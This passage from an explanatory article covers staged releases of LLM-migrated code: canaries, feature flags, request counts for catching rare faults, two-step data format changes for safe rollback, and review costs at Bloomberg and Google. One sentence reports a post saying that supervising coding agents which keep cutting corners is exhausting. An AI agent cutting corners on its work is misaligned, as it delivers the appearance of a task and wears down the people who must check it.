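An inverted access rule may not affect the error rate. Web servers usually report a refusal with a code in the 400s, the range for invalid or forbidden requests. Google notes that teams often leave these codes out of a canary's evaluation, because users cause many of them by mistyping addresses. A user wrongly let in receives code 200, which counts as a success.

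Counting refusals can also miss the fault. Suppose 100 people who are not administrators use share links during the canary, and 50 of the links have expired. The original refuses the 50 with expired links and the faulty version refuses the other 50, so the totals are identical. A scripted request with an expired link, repeated throughout the release, would reveal the fault because the team knows the request should be refused.

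A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. AWS describes deploying new code with the flag off, turning it on gradually, and turning it off again if something goes wrong, without reinstalling the old version. For the access rule it might look like this:

```python
if flag_on("new_access_rule", user):
    allowed = not refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now)
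else:
    allowed = allow(admin, has_link, expires_at, now)
```

The team can put each translated rule behind a feature flag and release the rules one at a time. Each flag adds a condition that someone could invert by mistake, so the tests have to cover both settings.

Teams can also stage a release by product. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. According to passages quoted on a forum, the Rust version first shipped inside Anthropic's coding tool on 17 June, and was then available as a trial build before the general release. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change in the coding tool. This is good evidence against frequent crashes but not against silent faults, which few users would notice.

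### How many requests a staged release needs

Suppose one request in 10,000 exposes a fault, and that requests are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n requests exposes it is:

```text
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n
```

It takes about 46,050 requests to have a 99% chance of triggering a fault that affects one request in 10,000. In *You're already running canary servers*, Keleher prefers requiring a set number of requests without a server error to watching many noisy measurements, and suggests 50,000. That many requests give a 99.3% chance of triggering a one-in-10,000 fault, but only about a 5% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million fault.

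The time this takes depends on how much traffic reaches the new version. For a service with 100,000 requests a day:

| Type of release | Requests a day to the new version | Time to reach 46,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all traffic | 100,000 | 11 hours |
| Canary with 5% of traffic | 5,000 | 9 days |
| Canary with 1% of traffic | 1,000 | 46 days |

Real requests are not independent, and a fault may appear only during a monthly billing run or for a rare type of customer. A longer release is therefore more useful than one that handles the same number of requests in a single busy afternoon.

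A shadow run compares every answer automatically, but a canary may also depend on users to notice and report wrong answers. If one affected user in 50 reports the problem, the team receives a report for one request in 500,000. For a 99% chance of hearing about the fault, it would need about 2.3 million requests to the new version, which would take more than a year at 5,000 a day.

### Rollback and damaged data

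Rolling back means replacing the new version with the old one. It can fail if the new version has already saved data that the old one can't read. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives this as the most common obstacle. Some of Reddit's Python services would have faced this problem if the Go version had gone live before its developers corrected the format.

Amazon changes a data format in two steps so that a team can undo a failed release. To move from XML to JSON, for example, the team first deploys a release that can read both formats but still writes XML. The team checks that every server has this release and waits, usually for a few days, before deploying a second release that writes JSON. If the second release fails, the team can return to the first, which can read everything saved so far. The team can no longer return to the original version, which can read only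 XML.

Amazon also rehearses the change in a test environment. It installs the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then reverses the process while simulated users keep sending requests. Earlier rehearsals used a single server, so the two versions never ran at the same time and the tests missed faults that appeared only when both were running.

Even a successful rollback changes only the code. Suppose an inverted condition waives a $24.95 fee on 500 orders. After a rollback, the next customer pays the right amount, but 500 records are still wrong and the company is short by $12,475. Restoring a backup from before the release would also erase every correct order since then. The team has to find the affected orders and recalculate them, which is much easier if each record shows which version of the program wrote it. If the error instead let people read documents they shouldn't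 have seen, the team can't undo that.

### Costs and the strength of the evidence

All these precautions take people's time, which models have made the scarcer resource. Bloomberg's system opened 2,333 pull requests for the teams that owned the code, and two months or more later the teams had merged 729. The results differed between the two migrations:

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
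| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged (%) | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Rejected (%) | 8.1 | 21.8 |
| No decision (%) | 57.7 | 67.7 |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to checking. The system compiled and tested each C++ project before anyone saw the change, whereas a mistake in a Python package might appear only after its owners had deployed it. But the C++ projects were also more alike, and a part-time engineer helped with their reviews, so better checking may explain only part of the gap. The low rates don't necessarily mean the code was bad. Neither migration was urgent, and in 34 of 51 Python projects that rejected the change, the owners later completed the migration themselves.

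Google also reports that human review was the main bottleneck in an automated migration. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) says the migration covered 5,359 test files in three months, and people committed about 87% of the model's code without editing it. Mindstone's post adds that supervising agents that keep cutting corners is exhausting and risks burnout.

Running two versions also costs money. Keeping a complete second copy of a system ready so that a team can switch back at once takes twice the resources, and a shadow run needs its own data stores. For a small internal tool, carefully comparing the two versions before release may be a better use of effort.

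The published results mostly measure speed. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 39 migrations in which a model generated 74% of the code changes and developers estimated that they had saved half the time. These figures and the 87% don't measure how many silent faults reached users. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) states that it is an experience report and makes no comparison with other approaches.

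Planting faults is the best measured of these practices, although Meta counted useful tests rather than failures avoided later. The evidence for preserving bugs, keeping commits small, and using shadow runs, canaries and feature flags is engineers' experience, much of it from ordinary software releases. None of these accounts compares similar migrations with and without a given practice.
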